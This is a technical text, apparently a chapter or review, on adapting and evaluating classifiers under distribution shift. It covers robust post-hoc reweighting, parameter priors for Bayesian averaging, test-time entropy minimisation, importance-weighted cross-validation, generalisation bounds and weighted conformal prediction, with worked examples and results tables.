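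In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) adjust a trained classifier's predictions instead of retraining it. They pick reference proportions, usually equal, and multiply the predicted probability of each class y by g_y/p_tr(y), where p_tr(y) is the class's proportion in the training data and g contains the proportions within a radius δ of the reference that give the highest loss. They prove that the resulting worst-case loss exceeds the minimum by at most a term of order 1/√n, for n validation examples, plus a term proportional to the average error in the original probabilities. Like expectation–maximisation, the method needs well-calibrated probabilities.

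The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the most common training class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The last column uses the worst class proportions whose relative entropy from equal proportions is at most 1.

| Proportions assumed | CIFAR-10, average over classes | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-100, average over classes | CIFAR-100, worst proportions in range |
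| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 69.3% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 6.5% |
| Worst near training (AdvShift) | 69.4% | 44.7% | 38.4% | 10.7% |
| Equal | 77.9% | 63.2% | 43.7% | 14.3% |
| Worst near equal | 80.2% | 71.6% | 43.2% | 25.6% |

All four measures favour methods centred on equal proportions, so the table is not a fair test of AdvShift. The method in the last row also learned its multipliers from a balanced validation set. For CIFAR-10, that set had about 500 images per class, while the rarest class had fewer than 50 training images. An analyst with truly rare classes would not have such a set.

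The worst proportions are hard to find when some classes have few examples. Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, point out that the variance of a class's estimated error is inversely proportional to its number of examples. If the true error is 50%, an estimate from ten examples has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Their method therefore shifts weight towards the class with the highest estimated error, regardless of how much higher it is, so it only needs to identify the worst class correctly. They also explain that equal proportions may fail to protect the worst class because they ignore differences in difficulty between classes. For example, two rare classes that resemble each other are harder to classify than a rare class that is distinct from the others.

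### Keeping the worst case plausible

The worst case may be one that nobody expects. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a marketing campaign in which minimising the maximum loss can mean assuming that there are no potential buyers. In the flu example, the worst case is a clinic where 52% of patients have flu if we use log loss, or 82% if the loss counts wrong labels.

They propose minimising the largest regret, which is the gap between a classifier's loss and the loss of the best classifier for the true proportions. This helps in marketing, where correctly identifying a buyer earns money but correctly identifying a non-buyer earns nothing. But they show that if correct decisions have the same loss in every class and any proportions are possible, the regret solution is the same as the ordinary worst-case one, so the flu classifier would still assume 52%.

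A more general reply is to restrict the set of proportions. AdvShift does this with a radius, and Gilet and colleagues let experts set a lower and an upper limit for each class. Suppose doctors are confident that between 2% and 30% of patients will have flu. The ordinary worst case is then 30%, while minimising the largest regret means assuming about 13%.

| Assumed share of flu | Loss if 5% have flu | Loss if 20% have flu | Loss if 30% have flu |
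| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (lowest worst-case loss) | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 13% (lowest worst-case regret) | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| The true share | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

If the true share is anywhere in the doctors' range, the loss from assuming 13% is at most about 0.08 bits higher than the loss from knowing the true share. If the doctors are wrong and 60% of patients have flu, the loss is 1.08 bits, which is worse than predicting 50% for everyone.

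## Choosing a prior over model parameters

Maximum entropy can also produce a distribution over models instead of a single fitted model. The analyst then averages the models' predictions. The method starts from a parameter prior, which is a distribution over the model's weights. Under covariate shift, this prior can determine the predictions for some test inputs, no matter how large the training set is.

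### From losses to a distribution over models

Let L(θ) be the average training loss of the model with weights θ, and let Q be the parameter prior. The analyst chooses the distribution P over models that minimises

Σ_θ P(θ)L(θ) + τ D(P‖Q),

with an integral in place of the sum if the weights are continuous. A larger τ keeps P closer to the prior. To solve the problem, define

P*(θ) = Q(θ) exp(−L(θ)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ_θ Q(θ) exp(−L(θ)/τ).

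The objective then equals τ D(P‖P*) − τ ln Z. Only the first term depends on P, and it is zero exactly when P = P*, so P* is the unique solution. This solution, called a Gibbs posterior, is a Gibbs distribution over models, with the training loss as its only feature. If L is the average log loss on n examples and τ = 1/n, then exp(−L/τ) is the likelihood and P* is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

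Suppose the prior gives 90% to a model with a loss of 0.6 and 10% to a model with a loss of 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the better model gets a posterior probability of 23%, and with τ = 0.01 it gets 99.96%.

*Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* (Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues, 2022) shows that if Q gives a set of models zero probability, so does P*, whatever the data. It also shows that as τ falls to zero, P* concentrates on the models with the lowest training loss that Q allows. These are the best models overall only if Q gives some probability to the models within any given distance of the lowest possible loss, a property that Perlaza and colleagues call coherence. Q can also be flat over all real numbers. The method then maximises entropy in the literal sense, but a solution exists only if Z is finite, and Z is infinite if some weight never affects the training loss.

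The formula for P* also implies that two models with the same training loss keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior. More training data can change those relative probabilities only if the models' losses on the new data differ. Perlaza and colleagues also consider penalizing D(Q‖P) instead of D(P‖Q). P is then proportional to Q(θ)/(β + L(θ)) for some constant β, and the same property holds.

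### Maximum entropy discrimination

In *Maximum entropy discrimination*, Jaakkola, Meila and Jebara (1999) replace the average loss with a constraint for each training example. Let the labels be −1 and 1, and let s_θ(x) be a model's score. They find the distribution closest to the prior that satisfies

E[y_i s_θ(x_i) − γ_i] ≥ 0 for every training example i.

The required margin γ_i is also uncertain. Its prior favours values near 1 but allows lower ones, so the constraints have a solution even if no model separates the classes. The solution is the prior multiplied by exp(Σ_i λ_i(y_i s_θ(x_i) − γ_i)) and normalised, with λ_i ≥ 0. Most of the λ_i are zero, so only a few examples determine the fit.

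The predicted label is the sign of the average score. For a linear score with a standard normal prior on the weights and a nearly flat prior on the intercept, the method is almost the same as a support vector machine. The two coincide when the classes are separable and the penalty for small margins grows without limit.

In this linear case, the fitted weights are normally distributed with mean Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i. Training changes only the mean, so the variance in every direction is still 1. The unchanged variance does not affect the predicted labels, which depend only on the average score, but it would affect predicted probabilities averaged over the weights.

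### Weights that training never uses

Suppose a logistic model has 20 inputs that are always zero in training. Their weights don't affect the fit to the training data, so the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. The weights wouldn't affect predictions if the test inputs came from the training distribution, but suppose a new sensor gives each of the 20 inputs a value of 0.5 at test. If the weights are independent with mean zero and prior variance 1, they add 20 × 0.5² × 1 = 5 to the variance of the score. With a prior variance of 0.0001, they add only 0.0005. The table shows the effect on a prediction when the other inputs give a score of 2.

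| Prior variance of unused weights | Variance added to the score | Chance that a sampled model reverses the label | Average predicted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 19% | 0.76 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | almost 0% | 0.88 |

More training data of the same kind would not change either row. The confidence of 0.88 is right if the new values are noise, but the lower confidence is appropriate if they measure something relevant that happened to be constant in training.

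In this linear model, averaging lowers the confidence but does not change the label, because the average score is still 2. In a neural network, the label can change too. Many networks have hidden units that output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If s is 0 for a clean image, the unit outputs 0. Giving s a variance of 5 raises the average output to 0.89, which later layers process as if the image had produced it. With the smaller prior variance, the average output would be about 0.009.

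*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) proves that the problem extends beyond inputs that are always zero. If the first layer's weights have independent normal priors, any linear relationship that holds for all training inputs leaves the prior distribution of one combination of weights unchanged. For example, if two pixels are always equal in training, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, so the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. A similar result holds for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, if all the training patches satisfy the same linear relationship.

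A single best fit avoids this problem. It uses the most probable weights under the posterior. For weights that the data provide no information about, these are the most probable values under the prior. If the prior peaks at zero, those weights are zero, so the new inputs have no effect.

### Bayesian averaging on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues compared Bayesian averaging with a single fit using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. In earlier work by Izmailov and others, a large network trained on CIFAR-10 was over five percentage points more accurate on clean images with averaging than with a single fit. On heavily pixelated images, however, averaging reached 44% accuracy and the single fit 69%.

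The table shows results for a smaller network on MNIST. The last column gives results for mean-field variational inference, an approximation that takes less compute and gives each weight an independent normal distribution.

| Test images | Single best fit | Bayesian average | Mean-field average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
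| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

The approximation that took less compute was at least as accurate as the close one on every kind of corruption. Izmailov and colleagues explain that independent distributions for each weight generally can't reproduce the prior along a combination of weights, so the approximation error happens to remove some of the harmful variance.

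Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding noise to the test images only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The single fit was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. When they added noise along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two methods were similarly robust.

*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) found the same pattern with a sampler whose predictions closely resemble those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The sampler's accuracy fell sharply as corruption increased, and a deep ensemble did better at every level of corruption. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Each network is approximately a single best fit, so its unused weights are close to zero.

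A small training sample can cause the same problem without any shift, because many directions that vary in the population are constant in the sample. With 50 MNIST training images, the single fit was 66.4% accurate and the Bayesian average was 53.4% accurate. With 1,000 images, both were about 90% accurate.

Izmailov and colleagues also tried cold posteriors, which raise the whole posterior, including the prior, to a power 1/T with T below 1. For an unused weight with a normal prior, this multiplies the variance by T, so setting T to 0.01 reduces a variance of 1 to 0.01. Lowering τ in the Gibbs posterior would not reduce this variance, because τ divides only the loss. Setting T to 0.01 helped against noise, but not consistently against other corruptions. Priors with heavier tails than the normal did not solve the problem either.

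### A prior aligned with the training inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose choosing the prior variance of first-layer weights according to how much the inputs vary. Their EmpCov prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. A direction in which the inputs have variance σ² gets a prior variance of ασ² + ε. If the inputs never vary in some direction, the prior variance there is just ε, so ε = 0.0001 gives the second row of the table for the logistic model. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

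For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior raised the accuracy of Bayesian averaging from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which changes random pixels to extreme values. With other networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it made Bayesian averaging competitive with deep ensembles.

The EmpCov prior helps only if the directions that vary little in training are also unimportant for the label. Izmailov and colleagues describe a hypothetical set of digits written on many kinds of wallpaper, where the wallpaper might vary more than the digits and the prior would then allow larger weights on the wallpaper. They found a related failure on MNIST when they added ten pixels that revealed the label in training but were uninformative at test. These pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them. A fully connected network reached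 87.0% accuracy with EmpCov and 90.8% with the ordinary prior.

EmpCov also hardly helped the convolutional network against brightness or fog corruptions, which add roughly the same amount to every pixel. Such a change has no effect on a filter whose weights sum to zero, so Izmailov and colleagues designed another prior that keeps this sum small. This prior greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but did not help against Gaussian noise. The analyst therefore needs some idea of the likely corruption to choose between these priors.

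Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that statisticians have long used a prior that does the opposite of EmpCov. Zellner's g-prior makes the covariance of the weights proportional to Σ⁻¹, so it allows larger weights where inputs vary less. If an input has a variance of 0.01 in training, its weight has a prior variance of about 0.01 under EmpCov and 100 under the g-prior, up to a scale factor. Wang and Aitchison suspect that the g-prior suits informative inputs measured on very different scales, while EmpCov suits images, where directions with little variation are usually uninformative. An analyst can't determine which situation applies from the covariance matrix alone.

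### Correcting pretrained networks

Wang and Aitchison also show that using EmpCov is equivalent to transforming the inputs. If we ignore ε and the overall scale, weights with covariance Σ produce the same distribution of scores as standard normal weights applied to inputs multiplied by Σ^(1/2). This multiplication removes any direction in which the training inputs did not vary.

EmpCov changes only the first layer, and the analyst has to sample the posterior again. For a large network, one sample took an hour on 512 of Google's specialised chips. Wang and Aitchison therefore developed ShiftMatch, which works on existing samples. At each layer, it transforms the features h of a batch of test inputs into

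m_tr + (h − m_te) Σ_te^(−1/2) Σ_tr^(1/2),

where m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in the training and test data. The transformed features have the training mean and covariance. Applied to the training data, the formula changes nothing, so the original posterior remains valid. In images, Wang and Aitchison match the covariances between pixel positions separately for each channel, with a simplified covariance matrix that keeps the computation manageable.

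On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ShiftMatch improved accuracy by 24.6% for Bayesian averaging and 12.4% for ensembles. Matching only the mean and variance of each channel improved it by 21.9% and 10.6%, so this simpler correction accounted for most of the benefit. After ShiftMatch, Bayesian averaging and ensembles performed very similarly.

Unlike EmpCov, ShiftMatch needs a batch of test inputs with the same corruption. It also assumes that any change in the features' mean and covariance is an error to remove, which can be wrong under ordinary covariate shift. In the plant survey, a feature that is 1 in valleys and 0 in uplands has a mean of 0.8 in training and 0.2 at test, with the same variance. ShiftMatch would add 0.6 to every test value. A logistic model that correctly predicted the plant at 50% of valley sites and 10% of upland sites would then predict 79% and 29%.

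### Using test inputs to express doubt

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) make the parameter prior depend on the test inputs. They consider a logistic model with an input that equals 1/2 throughout training. Its effect cannot be separated from the intercept using the training data, but a test input with a different value shows that the distinction matters.

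With two labels, the prior is proportional to the product of p(0|x,θ)p(1|x,θ) over all the training inputs and the test input. Each factor is largest when the model gives both labels a probability of 50%. If two models give the same probabilities on the training inputs, but at the test input one gives label 1 a probability of 50% and the other 90%, the prior makes the first model 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, times as probable as the second.

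The formula has a side effect on the training inputs because it is equivalent to adding two invented examples at every input, one with each label. If the real label at some input is always 1, a flexible model would fit two ones and one zero, and predict a 67% probability of label 1 however large the sample is.

Slavutsky and Blei report that their method was the most accurate in all six of their image classification experiments, but this effect would not change accuracy, because the more likely label stays the same. Also, 10% of the training images had the property that most test images had, so the model had some information about the shift.

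When test inputs are unavailable during training, the paper simulates shifts by drawing small samples from the training data. Sampling can change how often a value occurs but cannot create a new one. An input that is constant in the training data is constant in every sample, so the simulations cannot reproduce the shift in the paper's example.

### Using test inputs to express confidence

Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, make the opposite assumption, that each test input has one clear label even though the analyst doesn't know it. A photograph for a classifier of cars and bicycles, for example, usually shows one or the other. They multiply the parameter prior by

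exp(−a × average entropy of p(y|x,θ) over the test inputs),

where a sets the strength of the assumption. With a = 1 and a single test input, a model that predicts 90% is now about 1.4 times as probable as one that predicts 50%.

Zhou and Levine's preference for low entropy on test inputs conflicts with maximum entropy. The robust classifier of Liu and Ziebart keeps entropy on those inputs as high as the training averages allow. Low entropy is useful only if the labels are clear and the model's guesses are mostly right. In the plant survey, minimising entropy would push the correct prediction of 50% for valley sites towards 0% or 100%.

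The conflict concerns labels rather than models. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) writes this kind of update as a Gibbs posterior whose loss is the entropy of the predictions. The update therefore minimises the entropy of the labels while keeping the distribution over models close to its prior in relative entropy. Jaakkola and colleagues had used unlabelled examples in a similar way. They treated the missing labels as uncertain but still required a margin for each example, which favours models with clear predictions.

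Averaging over models can restore some of the lost uncertainty. If six of ten models give label 1 a probability of 95% and the other four give it 5%, the average is 59%. Zhou and Levine therefore train an ensemble of networks and approximate the training posterior around each one with a normal distribution. They then adapt each network to the test inputs and average the predictions. The table gives their accuracy and log loss, in nats, on CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest corruption, after one pass through the test inputs.

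| Adaptation | One network | Ten networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.9%, loss 1.89 | 61.7%, loss 1.54 |
| Feature means and variances | 82.4%, loss 0.86 | 86.0%, loss 0.47 |
| Also minimise entropy | 84.3%, loss 0.79 | 87.3%, loss 0.44 |
| Also minimise entropy, with the training posterior | 84.8%, loss 0.78 | 87.8%, loss 0.43 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from updating the means and variances of the features, and most of the remaining reduction in log loss came from averaging ten networks. Minimising entropy improved both slightly. When Zhou and Levine continued to minimise entropy for five passes without the training posterior, a single network's accuracy rose to 85.2%, but its log loss also rose, from 0.79 to 0.85, because its predictions became overconfident.

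The training posterior, which serves as the prior during adaptation, also keeps the networks' weights from changing too much. Without this prior, adapting all the weights reduced accuracy to nearly zero on many ImageNet corruptions. But the prior was too restrictive when the shift was large. For example, networks trained on photographs of house numbers adapted better to MNIST's handwritten digits without it.

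Entropy minimisation remains the standard objective for adapting models at test time. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the usual reason, that many shifts reduce a model's confidence without changing its predicted class. Most methods therefore adapt only to inputs on which the model is fairly confident. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) notes that the objective raises only the top label's probability, which does not suit images with several correct labels.

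Low entropy does not identify a good model either. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of the same adaptation method on blurred images that differed only in their random seed. One run ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, while the other ended with a slightly lower entropy of 0.241 but an accuracy of only 34.6%.

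## Tuning and checking a model without labelled test data

Most of the methods described so far have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the margins, the cap on the weights or the variance of a parameter prior. Analysts usually choose them by cross-validation, but ordinary cross-validation measures loss in the training population, and the best setting there may not be the best for the test population.

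### Why cross-validation picks the wrong penalty

A penalty reduces noise and adds bias, and the balance between them can differ across kinds of input. Suppose an analyst measures a soil property at 80 valley sites and 20 upland sites to estimate its average in each terrain. The true averages are 0 in the valleys and 1/3 in the uplands, and the measurement noise has variance 1. With a squared penalty of strength k, the estimate for each terrain is the sum of its measurements divided by n + k, where n is its number of sites. The table gives the expected squared error, excluding the noise in new measurements. In the test region, 20% of sites are in valleys and 80% are in uplands.

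| Penalty k | Valleys | Uplands | Training mix | Test mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| 80 | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.059 |

The penalty reduces error in the valleys, where the true value is zero, and increases it in the uplands. Ordinary cross-validation estimates error on the training distribution, so on average it scores the penalised model better, even though the penalty raises the test error by 39%.

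*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) warns that settings tuned on training data can also make a model overconfident at test. It cites a finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that how researchers choose settings can matter more than the method they are testing. With a consistent procedure for choosing them, carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the methods designed for new populations.

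### Weighting the held-out losses

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct the estimate with the density ratio:

1. Estimate the density ratio p_te(x)/p_tr(x) at every training input, using unlabelled test inputs.
2. Divide the labelled training data into several parts.
3. For each candidate setting, fit the model to all parts but one and compute its loss on each example in the part left out.
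4. Multiply each loss by that example's density ratio and average the results.
5. Repeat with each part left out in turn, average again, and choose the setting with the lowest value.

In the plant survey, an intercept-only model predicts 42% everywhere when γ, the exponent that flattens the training weights, is 0, and 18% when γ is 1. The table gives the log losses in bits that a large sample would produce.

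| γ | Loss in valleys | Loss in uplands | Ordinary cross-validation | Weighted cross-validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary cross-validation chooses γ = 0 and the weighted version chooses γ = 1, which is right for the region.

If each part contains a single example, the expected value of the weighted estimate equals the expected test loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The model is fitted without the left-out example, so that example's weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's test loss, as it would be for any fixed model. The proof works for any loss and any fitting method, but it requires covariate shift and the true density ratio. Under label shift, the same argument holds with p_te(y)/p_tr(y) as the weight.

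Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation by fitting a straight line to a curved function, with 150 training examples and test inputs near the edge of the training range. The values of γ it chose gave an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best γ in each run. On 14 sets of brain recordings, it did better than ordinary cross-validation on three and never did worse. However, the largest gain was 1.3 percentage points, or one to two of the 112 test examples.

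### When the weighted estimate is too noisy

In the straight-line test, the 150 examples had an effective sample size of only about ten. The weighted estimate still worked because the candidates performed so differently at test. Noise can hide smaller differences. With an effective sample size of 40, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the estimate could not reliably distinguish it from one of 25% unless the two models made mostly the same mistakes.

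To check whether the held-out data show which of two candidate models is better, an analyst can subtract one model's weighted loss from the other's on each example, then compare the average difference with its standard error. If the average is less than about two standard errors from zero, the data don't clearly show which model is better. This check can fail if the held-out data contain none of the inputs with large weights.

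Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, show that in small samples the weighted loss is usually too low and occasionally far too high. It is too low when the held-out sample misses heavily weighted inputs, because the estimate then leaves out their losses. The rare overestimates balance this out on average, but an analyst with a single small sample will usually get an underestimate.

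*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the variance with a control variate, a quantity whose true average is known. The weights can be used as the control variate because they should average 1. If they average 1.2 in the held-out data, heavily weighted examples are probably overrepresented, and the analyst can adjust the loss to compensate. The adjustment led to better settings, but it cannot make up for kinds of input missing from the data.

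*On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) notes that estimating the weights adds error on top of cross-validation's own variance. If the analyst fits and checks the model with the same wrong weights, the check will not reveal the mistake. Nor will it reveal a change in p(y|x). Tuning by minimax risk avoids cross-validation, but it relies on margins that may be too narrow.

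### What a general bound can certify

A bound would guarantee that the test error is below some value. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove one for two-class problems that does not assume covariate shift or label shift:

test error ≤ training error + d + J.

Any two classifiers in the set under consideration disagree at one rate on training inputs and at another, possibly equal, rate on test inputs. Thequantity d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. The joint error J is the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single classifier in the set achieves.

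The proof compares the fitted classifier with the one that achieves J. At test time, the fitted classifier's error is at most the other classifier's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most d higher than in training, where it is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d, but J depends on the test labels. In the earlier example, half of the training inputs and 62% of the test inputs have x = 1, and p(y=1|x) is 0.8 when x = 1 and 0.2 when x = 0. The classifier that predicts y = x has a training error of 0.20, and d is 0.12.

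| p(y\|x) at test | J | Bound | True test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Reversed | 0.93 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The test inputs are identical in both rows, so without labels the analyst cannot tell which bound applies. Even the first bound is worse than guessing, because J includes the label noise twice.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough test labels to estimate J would not need to adapt a model. In their experiments on product reviews, they assumed that J was negligible. Even so, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2 for classifiers trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on reviews of clothing. They also left out the term for sampling error, on the grounds that they had many unlabelled reviews. With 6,000 reviews of each kind and 1,600 features, that term in the theorem is about 9, although the error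 rate being bounded cannot exceed 1.

The formula was still useful for tuning. The weight given to a few labelled test examples, relative to the training data, was chosen by minimising an approximate version of the formula, and that weight also gave a low test error. A bound can therefore be useful for ranking settings even when its value provides no guarantee.

J drops out if we assume covariate shift. *An Information-theoretical Approach to Semi-supervised Learning under Covariate-shift* (Aminian, Abroshan and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound in which the term for the shift depends on the relative entropy D(p_tr‖p_te) between the input distributions. For ordinary supervised training with a loss between 0 and 1, this term approaches √(D/2) as the training sample grows, provided the model does not simply memorise its examples. The limit is 0.12 in the example above but 0.64 in the plant survey,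 even though importance weighting would work well there.

### Bounds from entropic optimal transport

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) replaces J with a quantity that the analyst can estimate from labelled data. Chen and Xia revised the work in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026). The method pairs training inputs with test inputs by minimising the average distance within pairs plus β times the relative entropy of the pairing from an independent one. This is also a maximum-entropy problem. Independent pairing is the default, the constraints fix both input distributions, and the solution is a Gibbs distribution that favours nearby pairs.

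The bound is

test loss ≤ training loss + A × (input shift) + B × (label shift).

The input shift is the minimum value of the pairing objective, including the penalty. The label shift here is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs, not a change in class proportions. A and B limit how fast the loss can change as the input or the label changes. The bound covers regression and problems with many classes, and does not require the two populations to overlap.

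Estimating the bound requires labelled examples from both populations, so it does not help an analyst who has no test labels. An analyst who has them can average the test loss directly, but the bound also shows roughly how much of the possible loss comes from new inputs and how much from new labels.

The label-shift term can be positive even under pure covariate shift. In the two-value example with p(y|x) unchanged and a negligible β, the pairing moves 12% of the probability from x = 0 to x = 1. The label distributions at those two values differ by 0.6, so the term is 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072. The estimator compares individual labels, so noise inflates the term further, to about 0.36. In a simulation by Chen and Xia with a true label shift of 1, the estimator was 0.14 too high when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1.45 too high when the standard deviation was 2.

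They tested the bound on an enzyme-stability task, training on some enzyme families and testing on others. In their plots, the estimated bound closely follows the test error, both on this task and on handwritten digits whose colours had changed. On PACS, a collection of images in different styles, the bound was much looser, although it rose and fell with the error. They report no numerical measure of tightness for these tasks.

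The estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold for a given sample. The convergence theorem for covariate shift assumes β = 0, while the one for label shift requires β > 0, and both apply only above an unspecified sample size.

### Conformal prediction with weights

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees a minimum probability that the set contains the true label. A poor model makes the sets larger but does not invalidate the guarantee. The analyst sets aside labelled calibration examples and gives each a score, such as one minus the predicted probability of its true label. The set for a new input then contains every label whose score is below a cut-off calculated from the calibration scores.

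Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the cut-off to covariate shift in 2019. They weight each calibration score by its example's density ratio, and treat the new input, whose score is unknown, as having an infinite score with weight w(x). For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the lowest score such that calibration examples scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. If the density ratio is correct, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, for any model and any number of calibration examples. This guarantee is an average over calibration samples and test inputs, so coverage can be lower for particular groups.

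The prediction set can become uninformative where the density ratio is large. With 100 calibration examples whose weights add up to 100, a new input with a weight above about 11 holds more than 10% of the combined weight, so no finite cut-off exists and the set contains every label. For an input with a weight of 50, the calibration sample needs about 450 examples before the set can exclude any label.

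Conformal risk control extends the idea to other losses, such as the share of objects that a detector misses. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study losses that can rise as well as fall when the cut-off moves. The analyst tries m cut-offs in order and takes the first whose weighted calibration loss, plus a small allowance, is at most the target. With n calibration examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and density ratios no larger than W, the expected test loss exceeds the target by at most

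W × [√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m)))],

plus a term that becomes negligible once n is far above W². The last cut-off must also be safe, meaning that its test loss is below the target by some margin. The table gives the main term for 100 cut-offs.

| Largest density ratio W | Excess with 1,000 calibration examples | Examples needed for an excess of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06 | 1,300 |
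| 4 (plant survey) | 0.23 | 20,300 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 3.2 million |

The required sample size grows with the square of W. This is probably pessimistic, because the bound uses only the largest ratio, while the bounds of Cortes and colleagues depend mainly on the average squared weight.

Errors in the weights can also change the expected weighted loss. Aldirawi and colleagues show that, for any fixed cut-off, this change is at most the average absolute error in the weights. If an analyst believed that valleys covered 30% of the region when they actually covered 20%, the limit would be 0.2. The paper's object-detection experiment involved no shift, so it provides little evidence about how the weighted version performs.

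### How many test labels are enough

A random sample of labelled test examples gives a direct estimate of the error without a density ratio or any assumption about the shift. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

The table shows the result for 95% confidence and the smaller number that the usual normal approximation gives when the error rate is near 20%.

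| Precision | Guaranteed for any error rate | Approximate, for an error rate near 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±10 percentage points | 185 | 62 |
| ±5 percentage points | 738 | 246 |
| ±2 percentage points | 4,612 | 1,537 |

For most purposes, 250 labels are therefore a useful start. These numbers apply to one model chosen without looking at the labels. Guaranteeing ±5 points for all 20 models in a comparison requires 1,337 labels instead of 738, because 40/δ replaces 2/δ in the formula. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover log loss, but under the normal approximation, about 300 sites should be enough in the plant survey to measure the correct model's log loss to within 0.1 bits.

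Choosing between two models can take far fewer labels than measuring the error of either. With labels from 40 random test sites, the analyst would correctly choose the 18% prediction over the 42% prediction about 95% of the time. The 1,000 training examples with ten heavy weights are also about as informative as 40 test examples, but only if the weights are right and p(y|x) has not changed.

### Warning signs

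Some problems are visible before any test labels arrive. The causes in the table are the likeliest ones, and several can occur together.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Next checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few examples carry most of the weight | A large shift, or an input such as a date or site code that identifies the sample but does not affect the label | Inspect those examples. Remove inputs that only identify the sample, re-estimate the ratio, and see whether capping the weights changes the chosen model. |
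| Predictions are near-uniform everywhere | Small values of p_tr(x)/p_te(x) accumulated over many inputs, wide margins, or features that say little about the label | Plot the inverse ratio at the test inputs. Refit with the ratio set to 1, then try narrower margins or richer features. |
| An estimated class proportion is zero | A class that is really absent, a small sample, a classifier that confuses classes, or a change in p(x\|y) | Look at the value before negative estimates were set to zero, and its standard error. Compare the confusion-matrix estimate with calibrated maximum likelihood. |
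| No distribution satisfies the constraints | Facts from different years or populations, facts outside the range of the training data, margins that are too narrow, or a false label-shift assumption | Check definitions and units. Remove constraints one at a time, and find the smallest widening of the margins that makes a solution possible. |
| Results change sharply with the default distribution | Test inputs with little training support, too few examples, or features that cannot express how the truth differs from the default | Find the inputs where the predictions disagree and label some of them. Until then, report the range of results. |
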